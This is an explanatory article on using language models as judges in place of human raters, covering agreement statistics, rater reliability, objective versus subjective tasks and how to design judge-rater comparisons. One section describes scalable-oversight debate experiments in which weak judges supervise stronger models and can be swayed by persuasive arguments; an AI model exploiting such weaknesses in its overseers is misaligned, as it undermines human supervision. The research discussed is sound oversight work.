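# Can Language Models Stand In for Human Raters? Testing Model Judges on Simple Objective Tasks First

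## What it means for a model to stand in for a human rater

Researchers used to pay people to grade samples of text from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2023 they have increasingly given the grading to another language model, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes three uses for the results: measuring how well a model performs, improving models during training, and producing labelled data.

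In each case a model does work that people used to do, so it matters whether the model can stand in for them. Standing in for a human rater can mean three different requirements, and a model can meet one while failing another.

### One verdict from start to finish

A *judge* is a language model that grades, labels or compares texts. A *rater* is a person who does the same work. (Many papers call both of them judges, which makes comparisons between the two hard to follow.)

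Take a trivia question: which river flows through Vienna? The question comes with a *reference answer*, an answer that somebody has already established as right. Here it is "the Danube", with "Donau" as an accepted alternative. Some other language model, the *answering model*, replies that Vienna lies on the Danube, Europe's second-longest river. That reply is the *candidate answer*, the text that needs a grade. The judge receives the question, the reference answers and the candidate answer, along with instructions such as these:

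> Decide whether the candidate answer gives the same information as one of the accepted answers. Ignore differences in wording, and ignore extra detail unless it contradicts the accepted answer. Reply only "correct" or "incorrect".

The judge returns "correct", and a program records the verdict. After the last question, the program reports the share of correct answers as the answering model's score. A human rater would get the same three texts and the same instructions. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) used this format in *Judging the Judges*, a large experiment on trivia answers, and built the judges' prompt from the guidelines they had written for human raters.

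Other formats don't use a reference answer. A judge can score a single answer, say from 1 to 10, or pick the better of two answers.

### From objective to subjective tasks

The Vienna question is an *objective task* because it has a right verdict that one can establish independently of anyone's taste. It is also a *simple* objective task, because ordinary raters who work independently will nearly always agree on it. Judging whether a long mathematical proof is valid is objective but not simple, because most ordinary raters could not follow the proof and so would not agree on the verdict. In a *subjective task*, competent raters may differ without any of them being mistaken.

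Most real grading falls between the objective and subjective extremes. Matching a trivia answer to a reference is at the objective end. Checking whether a text follows an instruction is nearly as objective if the instruction is "use at most three sentences", but less so if it is "keep the tone friendly".

Rating a summary involves both kinds of judgment. Checking whether the source article supports every claim in the summary is mostly a factual matter, while judging how well the summary reads is less so, and researchers ask about it in different ways. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at SummEval, a widely used collection of human-rated summaries, whose raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries at once. Later studies tested model judges against those ratings but asked for scores on other scales, including 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. One of these studies gave the judge no definition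 of fluency.

Persuasiveness is one of the more subjective qualities to rate. A speech may persuade one competent listener and not another, and there is no fact about which of them judged it correctly. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) could therefore test model judges of debate speeches only against human raters. It replaced one rater at a time with a model and checked whether agreement within the group fell. With some models it did not fall, though strong models tended to give lower scores than the human raters did.

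Agreement tends to weaken as tasks become more open-ended, for people as well as for models. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three human raters and a model judge scored people's work on several tasks. The raters agreed most with one another on image generation, the only task with an external target to compare against, and the judge also agreed most with the raters on that task. Both kinds of agreement were lower on the two open-ended tasks. Low agreement between a judge and human raters may therefore be due more to the task than to the judge.

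### Why researchers turned to models

A program can grade short factual answers by comparing strings, which is an older and cheaper method than using people or model judges. The strictest version, exact match, accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, so it would reject the Vienna reply, which is a whole sentence. A looser version accepts any reply that contains a reference answer. It would accept the Vienna reply, but it would also accept "the Rhine, not the Danube" when the reference answer is "the Danube". Chat models make these errors more common because they surround their answers with explanation. Open-ended questions may have no reference answer, and then string comparison can't be used.

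People handle such variety easily, but using them takes money and time. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students produced 10,800 labels by checking model answers against known right answers. Each worked for about six hours and received a $75 gift card, which comes to roughly two cents a label. That is close to the best case, since the students checked about ten answers a minute and harder material takes far longer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) needed more than a thousand hours of raters' time for one set of experiments on reading comprehension.

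Researchers were considering models for this work by the end of 2022, when *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (2022) tested an early OpenAI model as a labeller. Three papers from the following year increased interest in the idea.

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Both sorted tweets and news articles, for instance by whether a tweet was about content moderation. The paper measured accuracy as agreement with labels from trained political science students, on texts where two of the students agreed. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the workers' on average, and each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the workers' price.

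In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) tested whether models could assess the quality of texts rather than sort them. They gave four models and three English teachers the same instructions and 400 stories, half written by people and half by GPT-2, an older and much weaker model. The teachers rated the human stories higher for grammar, cohesion, likability and relevance, as did the two strongest models, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003. The other two models showed no clear preference.

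The best-known figure for agreement between a model and human raters comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They collected six models' answers to 80 open-ended questions and asked GPT-4 and 58 raters, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. GPT-4 and a rater agreed 85% of the time, while two raters agreed 81% of the time. This is the source of the claim that GPT-4 matches human preferences with "over 80%" agreement. Both figures exclude comparisons that ended in a tie. With ties included, agreement drops to 66% for GPT-4 with a rater and 63% for two raters. GPT-4 still agrees with a rater about as often as a second person does, but that is a modest standard because two people often disagree on questions like these.

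The practice has since grown enormously. For *Judge's Verdict* (2025), researchers compared 54 judges with expert raters on 1,994 question-answering items.

### Three things "standing in" can mean

The three 2023 papers all present models as replacements for people, but they test slightly different things. One can ask whether a judge *matches people* by giving the verdict raters would have given, whether it *is right*, or whether it leads a study *to the same conclusion* as raters would have, such as that one answering model beats another.

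An invented example shows how these can differ. Suppose two models, X and Y, each answer ten trivia questions. X gets seven right and Y gets five. The raters accept all the right answers, but also one wrong answer from X and two from Y. Three judges then grade the same answers. An accurate judge accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. A harsh judge agrees with the raters, except that it rejects four right answers from each model. A near-copy differs from the raters on two answers, rejecting one of X's right answers and accepting one more of Y's wrong ones.

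| | Correct answers counted for X | Correct answers counted for Y | Verdicts that match the raters | Right verdicts | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 8 | 7 | – | 17 of 20 | X |
| Accurate judge | 7 | 5 | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 | X |
| Harsh judge | 4 | 3 | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | X |
| Near-copy | 7 | 8 | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Y |

The near-copy agrees with the raters more than any other judge does, but it is the only one that gives the wrong winner. The harsh judge is wrong more often than random guessing would be, yet it still leads to the right conclusion because it is equally harsh on both models. The conclusion depends on how a judge's errors are spread across the answering models, which an overall agreement figure does not show.

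Something similar happens in real data. Chiang and Lee found that text-davinci-003 and the teachers both rated the human stories higher as a group, but their ratings of individual stories were only loosely related. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.12 to 0.43. *EuroExec* (2026) reported a different mismatch. Its judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, correlated with raters more strongly than the raters correlated with one another, but it exaggerated the differences between models by scoring the best too high and the worst too low.

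A claim that a model matches human raters must also specify which humans. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) uses 1,600 summaries rated by two separate panels. One judge's scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with those of three experts, but only between 0.03 and 0.07 with those of five crowd-workers. The crowd-workers' combined ratings were reliable, which suggests they were not careless, and the experts' scores predicted those ratings no better than the judge's did. The two panels seem to have valued different things. Gilardi and colleagues' result depends on a similar choice of raters, since ChatGPT outperformed the crowd-workers on a scale that the trained students defined.

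Another problem is that raters may have no settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes produce "non-attitudes", answers they give only because somebody asked. A model's high agreement with such answers is not evidence that it has captured the raters' preferences.

Correctness is a clearer standard, but it applies only to objective tasks. A rating of persuasiveness or charm has no correct value beyond what people think, so only the other two demands apply.

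### When a better judge is a worse stand-in

A judge that is more accurate than people may still not be a safe replacement for them, depending on what the study is for. Experiments on AI debate are the clearest example.

These experiments are part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In a debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a less capable judge reads the transcript and picks one. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, equally likely to be right or wrong, and the judge asks it questions. The judge is eventually meant to be a person, but Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models instead, "to reduce cost and enable faster iteration speed".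 This let them cover nine tasks with about five million model calls, which no panel of human raters could have managed.

Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but it was less clear whether debate was better than giving the judge no help. On questions where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the result depended on the judge. GPT-3.5 did better with debate, while Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest, both did better alone. Kenton and colleagues set these last two results aside because they thought Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate, and because Gemini Pro 1.5 was the same model as the debaters, so its result "doesn't inform much about scalable oversight".

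The most accurate judge was therefore a poor stand-in. A judge that already knew every answer would score 100% with debate, with consultancy and with no help, so the experiment would show no difference between the three and reveal nothing about whether debate helps people, who do not know every answer. To stand in for people here, a judge needs roughly the same gaps in knowledge and needs to fall for roughly the same bad arguments.

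Khan and colleagues tested debate and consultancy with both human raters and model judges, who had to answer questions about a story they could not read. Human raters were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. Model judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time. Both groups did best with debate and worst with no help, which is some evidence that models can stand in for people. But debate's lead over consultancy was 10 points for human raters and 22 for model judges, so a study with only model judges would have found an advantage for debate more than twice as large as the one for people.

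Models can also fail to match human raters by being more accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), model judges with human-like personas reached 78.5% accuracy after debates in which the debaters knew those personas, while human raters reached 70.1%. GPT-4o with no persona scored 69.8%, almost the same as the raters, but it may have made different mistakes.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was usually but not always correct and let them research its answers online. The participants then became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. A faithful stand-in for these people would have to do the same. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports another difference between people and models. If that finding holds widely, weak model judges may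 understate how much debate can help people correct their judgments.

Kenton and colleagues list the absence of human participants as a limitation, and newer models have not removed it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a variant of debate in which a critic may agree or disagree with a proposed answer. It helped the judge in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. People might check such objections more or less often than those judges did, but the experiment can't show which, because all its judges were models.

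## Why simple objective tasks are tested first

When a model judge and a human rater reach different verdicts on a debate, the cause is hard to find. Either may have missed a bad argument, or the question may have no clear answer. Simple objective tasks rule out most of these explanations, so researchers often start with them.

The case for testing simple objective tasks first rests on three claims. The first is that disagreement among raters hides a judge's errors, which follows from arithmetic. The second comes from measurement theory: agreement with people validates a judge only if the people's verdicts are sound. There is good evidence that this matters in practice. The third, that correctness should count before style, is a value judgment. Even together, these claims don't quite establish that a judge must pass a simple test before anyone can trust it with a subjective one.

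### How disagreement among raters hides a judge's errors

Thakur and colleagues chose trivia questions to separate the faults of the judges from the ambiguity of the task. Suppose a model judge and a human rater disagree on a tenth of the items. Ambiguity in the task may explain this if two human raters also disagree on about a tenth, but if they almost never disagree, nearly all of the gap must come from the judge.

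A little algebra shows how much difference the choice makes. Take a task with two possible verdicts, one of which is right. A rater gives the right verdict with probability r, and the judge does so with probability q. Assume for now that their mistakes are independent, so that an item that trips up the rater is no more likely than any other to trip up the judge. The two agree when both are right, which has probability qr. They also agree when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − r), since with two verdicts there is only one way to be wrong. Therefore:

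> agreement = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r) = (1 − r) + q(2r − 1)

The second form is more useful because it shows that when the judge's accuracy q improves, agreement improves by that amount multiplied by 2r − 1. If the raters are perfect (r = 1), the factor is 1 and agreement improves as much as accuracy does. If the raters are right half the time (r = 0.5), the factor is 0 and agreement stays at 50% however good the judge is.

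The table compares two judges, one of which makes ten times as many mistakes as the other.

| | Raters right 98.5% of the time | Raters right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of a 90% accurate judge with a rater | 88.8% | 70.0% |
| Agreement of a 99% accurate judge with a rater | 97.5% | 74.5% |
| Agreement of two raters with each other | 97.0% | 62.5% |
| Items needed per judge to tell the two judges apart | about 130 | about 1,550 |

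(The last row assumes a conventional significance test at the 5% level with 80% power, and a separate sample of items for each judge.)

With the less accurate raters, the gap between the judges shrinks by half, and a study needs twelve times as many items to detect it. The 90% judge also agrees with a rater more often than a second rater does, so a researcher could report that it had reached human level. That claim would be fair, since the judge is more accurate than those raters, but the comparison would not show that the judge gets one item in ten wrong. With the more accurate raters, the same judge agrees with a rater noticeably less often than a second rater does.

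Both values of r have some basis in real data. In Thakur and colleagues' study, three raters graded the same 1,200 answers, and on average each agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time. Agreement with the majority can differ from accuracy, because all three raters could make the same mistake and each rater's own vote helps form the majority, but the difference should be small for trivia answers. Agreement was high enough that the researchers used only one rater per answer for the rest of the study.

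The 75% figure is closer to what preference data shows. It implies that two raters agree on 62.5% of items, and Zheng and colleagues found 63% agreement on MT-Bench, their set of open-ended questions. The comparison is rough because MT-Bench raters could also call a tie, and many pairs of open-ended answers have no right verdict.

The weakest assumption in the derivation is that mistakes are independent. A fluent wrong answer may fool both the rater and the judge. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) derives a similar relation for classifiers tested against unreliable labels. It includes an extra term for how much the classifier's accuracy and the labels' error rate vary together, and warns that the two generally can't be expected to be independent. In the yes/no case, agreement changes by twice the covariance between whether the rater is right and whether the judge is right, so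 shared mistakes increase agreement.

When raters are unreliable, a worse judge can agree with them more often than a better one does, because it makes the same mistakes they do. If the raters are 75% accurate, the 90% accurate judge could agree with them anywhere from 65% to 85% of the time, depending on how many of its mistakes match theirs. The 99% accurate judge makes few mistakes, so its agreement must lie between 74% and 76%. If the raters are 98.5% accurate, the ranges are 88.5% to 91.5% for the worse judge and 97.5% to 99.5% for the better one, so the better judge always has the higher agreement. This is perhaps the strongest argument for simple tasks, because it does not assume that the judges' mistakes are independent of the raters'.

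Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this argument, without the algebra, in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. They noted that raters agreed on fewer than two-thirds of comparisons in MT-Bench and another popular preference dataset, where guessing would give 50% agreement. They argued that a judge that does well on such data may still be unable to assess objective properties, such as whether an answer follows its instruction. They built 419 pairs of answers in which only one answer follows the instruction, and experts agreed on 94% of the pairs.

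The new set separated judges that had seemed similar on earlier ones. GPT-4 with a plain prompt scored 93.5% on the ordinary part and 73% on the part where the wrong answers were superficially attractive. Judges based on ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Falcon did worse than chance on the second part. ChatGPT's result is partly due to how the set was built, because Zeng and colleagues had kept the pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got wrong.

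More recent models show a similar pattern. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges against MT-Bench preferences and against JudgeBench, a set of hard questions with labels for correctness. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. All 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on the preferences and between 0.27 and 0.88 on the correctness labels.

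Dilution would produce such a narrow band. If both verdicts are equally common and mistakes are independent, kappa equals (2q − 1)(2r − 1), where q and r are the accuracies of the judge and the raters. With raters who are 75% accurate, even a perfect judge would score only 0.50. The best of the 21 judges scored about that, though MT-Bench allows ties and the formula does not. Dilution is probably not the whole explanation, because JudgeBench's questions are hard and the judges' accuracy may vary more on hard questions than on ordinary ones.

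### Agreement with people is only as good as people's verdicts

Agreement between a model judge and human raters supports the judge only if the humans' verdicts were sound. Chehbouni and colleagues develop this criticism using measurement theory, the branch of social science that studies how to measure abstract qualities. They argue that early studies of judges relied mostly on *convergent validity*, under which a new measure counts as valid if its results correlate with those of an already validated measure of the same thing.

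The older measure, human ratings, may never have been validated. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of computer-generated text, which found that studies often defined their criteria inconsistently or not at all and gave raters vague instructions. If raters understood the criteria differently, a correlation with their ratings is hard to interpret.

The main example is the rating of fluency in SummEval, where later studies changed the wording of the instructions as well as the scale. For the original raters, fluency meant whether individual sentences were well written and grammatically correct. One later study gave its judge a different definition, which also covered spelling, punctuation and word choice. Another used the original definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. A third gave no definition and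 asked which summary was more fluent "relative to the passage".

If a model judge's scores on a subjective task correlate with human raters' scores, it is unclear what the two have in common. If they don't correlate, the judge may have failed, or it may have answered a different question from the raters. There is much less room for this confusion when the judge only has to check whether an answer names the Danube.

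Raters can be consistent without their ratings being useful for comparing systems. In Narayanan's comparison of experts and crowd-workers, both panels were consistent, but only the experts' ratings varied with the system that wrote the summary. The crowd-workers' ratings varied with the source article and showed no detectable difference between systems, so they would have been useless for choosing one.

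When Narayanan moved from the smallest judge to one 64 times as large, the average correlation with the experts' ratings rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd-workers' ratings never rose above about 0.05. Anyone who had only the crowd-workers' ratings would have concluded that the larger model was no better at judging summaries. The study does not establish that the experts were right. The panels also followed different procedures, with the experts rating in two rounds and seeing one another's scores before the second.

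Uncertain human labels can also make a judge look better than it is. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined several datasets in which more than one person had labelled each item. In one of them, MNLI, five raters decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Claude 3 Sonnet, an early 2024 model, labelled each item 20 times, and its most common label was used as its verdict. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance.

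| Items | Share of the set | Raters with one another | Judge with the raters' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five raters agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over the whole set, the judge seems to agree with people slightly more than they agree with one another. But on the clearest items it agrees with them much less than they agree with one another, and it contradicts a unanimous panel about one time in nine. Its apparent advantage comes entirely from the contested items, where its agreement with people drops but the raters' agreement with one another drops further.

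The comparison exaggerates the contrast in two ways. The 1.00 is guaranteed because that row contains only unanimous items, and a sixth rater would presumably have disagreed sometimes. Agreeing with a majority is also easier than agreeing with another individual, because a majority vote removes some of the noise. Neither problem affects the one-in-nine figure, which is not visible in the overall figures.

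Elangovan and colleagues also simulated a program that assigned labels at random. When enough items were uncertain, the random labels appeared to match people better than people matched one another. This happens because, when two raters give opposite verdicts on a yes/no item, any third verdict must agree with one of them. The researchers recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement, which in effect isolates the simple items in a mixed dataset.

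*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) draws a less cautious conclusion from the same kind of data. It reviews earlier work and concludes that well-prompted judges match or exceed human agreement in subjective domains. That may well be correct, but human agreement is a modest standard in those domains, and it is the same standard that GPT-4 met on MT-Bench. On a simple objective task, human agreement is a demanding standard, and researchers can also check the raters' shared verdict against an encyclopedia.

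### Correctness before style

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) give a different kind of reason for testing objective skills. They propose that a judge choosing between two answers should first prefer the one that follows the instruction. If both do, it should prefer the one that is factually and logically correct, and it should choose by style only if both are correct.

The paper's example is the question "What is the capital of Spain?" The answer "1+1=2" is true but ignores the question, so a judge should prefer "Barcelona", which is wrong but attempts an answer. The judge should also prefer "Madrid" to "Barcelona", however elegantly someone argues for Barcelona. If both answers name Madrid, the judge may consider which one reads better.

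This is a claim about what ought to count in a verdict, not a finding about how models acquire skills. Tan and colleagues report no evidence that a model must be able to assess facts before it can assess style. A model that doesn't know the capital of Spain would, by their standard, be a bad judge of answers to questions about it, but it could still predict very well which of two paragraphs people will find better written.

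The order is persuasive as a norm for questions with short factual answers, but less so for longer texts, where correctness comes in degrees. Applied strictly, it would rank a barely readable essay with no errors above a clear one with a single wrong date, and many readers would disagree. For a poem, correctness may not apply at all.

People do not always follow the order either. Tan and colleagues note that when correctness is hard to check, raters may favour an answer because it sounds more plausible or is longer. If raters choose the wrong answer more than half the time, 2r − 1 becomes negative and a more accurate judge will agree with them less. Tan and colleagues therefore took their labels from known right answers instead of from raters. The resulting dataset is objective but deliberately not simple. Their argument supports testing judges on objective tasks, but the reason to begin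 with easy ones has to come from the raters' high agreement.

### Whether passing is a prerequisite

Requiring a judge to succeed on simple objective tasks before using it on anything harder is partly justified, because failing such a test is much more informative than passing it.

Failing a simple objective test is stronger evidence about a model's ability on subjective tasks than passing one. Suppose, for example, that half of the available models are good at rating persuasiveness. Grading trivia is easy, so suppose that 95% of those models would pass a test of it, as would 80% of the others. A model that fails would then have a 20% chance of being good at rating persuasiveness, down from 50%, while a model that passes would have a 54% chance.

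Failure on these tasks should probably count heavily. A model that cannot match an answer to a reference when given both probably has trouble reading the material or following the instructions, and a judge needs both abilities for any task. Many subjective ratings, such as those of summaries, also have a factual part. Passing shows only that the model has these basic abilities. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that judges and people converged on fact-based items, but that judges gave too little weight to qualities such as affordability and reassurance on items that called for advice.

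The invented figure of 95% can be disputed, though. A model that is weak on facts may still predict people's preferences well, in which case failing a factual test would be little evidence that it predicts them badly. Norman and colleagues' results seem to include an example. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked fifth of 21 at matching MT-Bench preferences but second from last on JudgeBench's correctness labels.

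The example is weaker than it looks. The MT-Bench scores were so close that fifth place (a kappa of 0.47) barely differed from seventeenth (0.43), and the judge in seventeenth place came fifth on JudgeBench. JudgeBench is also a hard test, and there is little reason to think that Llama 3.3 70B would fail a simple one, since two earlier Llama models of the same size were among the best judges in Thakur and colleagues' trivia study. A real counterexample would be a judge that fails on trivia but still predicts preferences reliably.

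Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built a predictor that used only surface features of two answers, such as length, punctuation and formatting. It picked the answer that MT-Bench raters preferred in 67.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They leave open how much the raters themselves relied on length. Either way, a judge could get a fair part of its agreement with raters from features unrelated to whether an answer is right.

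Another experiment by Chen and colleagues used a test with known right verdicts to show that model judges can seem stable while missing changes that matter. They edited scientific claims, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes so that the claim went beyond its evidence, for example by deleting a "may". Three raters, who didn't know what each edit was meant to do, decided which edits had actually made a claim go beyond its evidence. Seven judges then assessed the claims. On average, they kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 32% of the edits that should have made a difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on the second measure, at 56%. Most of the seven were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones might do better.

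How much the objection matters depends on what the judge is used for. If a company only wants to predict which of two replies its users will choose, a judge that does this well is good enough, even if it scores poorly on facts. But a judge that favors appealing wrong answers is a serious problem if researchers will use its verdicts to train a model or to claim that one model gives better answers than another.

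Few of the researchers who favour objective tests claim that these tests must come first. Tan and colleagues come closest, writing that a strong judge "must first" determine whether an answer follows the instruction, and that anyone evaluating judges should "adhere strictly" to their order of criteria. But that order applies within a single verdict, so one could accept it and still test a judge's skills in any sequence.

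Others make weaker claims. Zeng and colleagues call objective properties "arguably more crucial" than the ones preference data captures. Thakur and colleagues conclude that "caution may be wise" in more complex settings, because even the best judges differed from raters on trivia. Norman and colleagues recommend testing every judge on both preferences and correctness, and do not put either first. Chehbouni and colleagues hold that researchers must assess validity in context. On that view, a good result on trivia would support using the judge for little beyond trivia.

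The better argument for testing judges on a simple task first is that it costs less. When human raters nearly always agree, one rater per item is enough, and a few hundred items can distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one. A subjective task requires several raters per item and far more items, so it makes sense to rule out judges that cannot grade trivia first.

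## How to set up the comparison and measure agreement

Suppose a team wants a model judge to grade answers to factual questions and has enough rater time to check it on a few hundred answers. The raters and the judge grade the same answers, and the team compares their verdicts. Decisions the team makes before calculating agreement, starting with which answers to use, largely determine how useful the figure is.

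### Drawing the items

The items should be a random sample of the texts that the judge will grade in real use. The sample should include answers from every model the judge will grade, because a judge may be accurate on one model's answers and lenient on another's. Thakur and colleagues drew 400 questions at random from TriviaQA, a public set of trivia questions, and had all nine of their models answer each one. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of what chatbots do when users dispute their claims, used a stratified sample of 320 responses. Stratified sampling sorts responses into groups, for instance by model and subject, and draws at random from each so that every group is represented.

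Random sampling works poorly when one verdict is rare. Arize's *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment*, a software vendor's guide, points out that if 5% of answers are wrong, 200 random answers will include only about ten wrong ones. That is too few to show how often the judge catches a wrong answer. One remedy is to sample by the judge's verdicts. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) took equal numbers of claims that its main judge had marked as supported and as unsupported.

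A sample split evenly between a judge's "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts is good for finding the judge's mistakes, but its overall figures need reweighting before they apply to real use. Suppose a judge marks 90% of all answers correct, and raters agree with 98% of its "correct" verdicts but only 70% of its "incorrect" ones. In the evenly split sample, agreement is 84% and the judge marks 14 points fewer answers correct than the raters do. Weighting the two groups at 90% and 10%, as in real use, raises agreement to 95% and shrinks the gap to about one point. These weights are known because the judge has already graded every answer.

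### One guideline for raters and judge

Raters and the judge should follow the same written guideline, to avoid the kind of mismatch that made the fluency ratings in SummEval hard to compare. The guideline has to settle the borderline cases that will come up. For example, Thakur and colleagues told raters to reject "December" when the reference answer was "December 20", but to accept "December 20, in Paris", and they based the judges' prompt on the raters' guideline.

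In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested judges on public datasets whose raters had followed each dataset's own instructions, while the judges read criteria that the researchers had written. On six of the seven datasets with graded scales, all three main language-model judges scored lower on average than the raters. The raters may have followed conventions that the new criteria left out. The models may also be reluctant to give top marks, or may share habits from their training. The data can't separate these explanations, but giving raters and judges the same instructions would have removed the first.

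Raters can interpret the same guideline differently. In the study of generative search, GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one rater had accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstated claims more strictly. A pilot round can expose such differences. Arize suggests having several people label 30 to 50 items and then revising the guideline where they disagree. The team should keep those items out of the final test, because the guideline has been revised to fit them, and should stop changing the guideline and the judge's prompt before the test begins.

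### Independent and blind raters

Several raters should label the same items without seeing one another's labels or the judge's, but each rater doesn't have to label every item. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, one expert labelled all 320 responses, and a second labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's.

*RobustMAD* (2026), which tests small models as assistants for detecting anomalies, instead showed its experts the right answer, the candidate answer, and the judge's score and explanation, then asked whether they agreed with the judge. They agreed 93.8% of the time. The researchers chose this method because scoring 370 answers on five qualities from scratch is tiring. They also picked experts who had not worked on the questions, but that doesn't reduce the influence of a score the expert has just read.

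That influence can be strong. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations by theme. Some saw labels suggested by a model, and many of them adopted those labels. When the researchers scored the models against the resulting labels, the models' measured performance rose significantly. The suggestions didn't save time. In the main set, people took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though an extra question about the suggestions accounts for some of the difference. Choosing themes is subjective, so the effect may be smaller when raters can check a verdict against a reference answer.

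Raters can still benefit from seeing a judge's verdicts after they have recorded their own labels. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled texts by characteristics of the speaker, showed raters the model's output only at that point, and the output sometimes included things they had missed. Such corrections can improve the labels, but agreement should be calculated from the original ones, because if a rater reconsiders only the disagreements, agreement on yes/no verdicts can rise but not fall.

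The write-up should also say who the raters were, given how far apart the two panels in Narayanan's comparison were.

When the task is to pick the better of two answers, their order also matters. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three small judges on 1,120 pairs, showing each pair in both orders. The judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 25%, 44% and 76% of the pairs. People were also inconsistent on about a third of pairs in the harder tasks. The model judge should therefore see every pair in both orders, and human raters should see each pair in a random order.

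Repeating the test in the same order would not reveal this problem. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had a test-retest reliability of 0.99, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. Yet the share of pairs in which it chose the first answer was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge.

### Measuring human agreement first

The team should measure agreement among the human raters before it looks at the judge's verdicts. Low agreement means the task is not simple or the guideline is unclear. The team can then revise the guideline and start again with new items. If it has already seen the judge's verdicts, it may be tempted to choose the revision that makes the judge look best.

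The comparison with the judge should then use the same items and the same measure. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, did this with 90 responses. Two raters agreed on 88.9% of them, and the judge agreed with a rater 86.7% of the time. Those are the right two figures to report, but 90 responses are too few to tell whether the judge is as consistent as a person or several points worse. Deciding whether a gap is small enough to justify replacing a rater requires a separate statistical test.

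A common error is to compare the judge with the raters' average while comparing the raters with one another individually. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), the judge's scores correlated more strongly with the average of three raters than the raters' scores did with one another. Averaging removes noise, as a majority vote does, and a formula shows how large the effect can be. If any two raters correlate at c, another rater of the same quality will correlate with the average of k raters at

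> c√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

With c = 0.40 and three raters, this is 0.52. A judge that scores 0.50 against the average therefore does slightly worse than a fourth rater would, even though 0.50 is higher than c.

A judge can agree with human raters about as well as they agree with each other and still get clear cases wrong, as happened with the MNLI labels. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* used a label with four values for what became of a chatbot's claim after the user disputed it. Cohen's kappa was 0.52 between judge and expert and 0.54 between the two experts. But when both experts chose the same value, the judge chose it only 45% of the time. That figure rose to 85% when the researchers merged the four values into two, for keeping or dropping the claim, so the judge could evidently make the coarse distinction but not the fine one.

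### Control items

The test should include some control items whose verdict is certain. For example, an answer that copies the reference answer word for word is correct, and "Yes" is incorrect when the question asks for the name of a river. Thakur and colleagues tried both kinds of item on their trivia judges. A judge that fails such items is probably not doing the task as intended, even if its agreement on the other items is high.

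Controls also show whether raters are paying attention. Schroeder and colleagues mixed two check questions into each person's 20 excerpts, and people failed 11.6% of the checks. The researchers had chosen these questions because nearly everyone in an earlier group agreed on the answers, so the answers were not quite certain.

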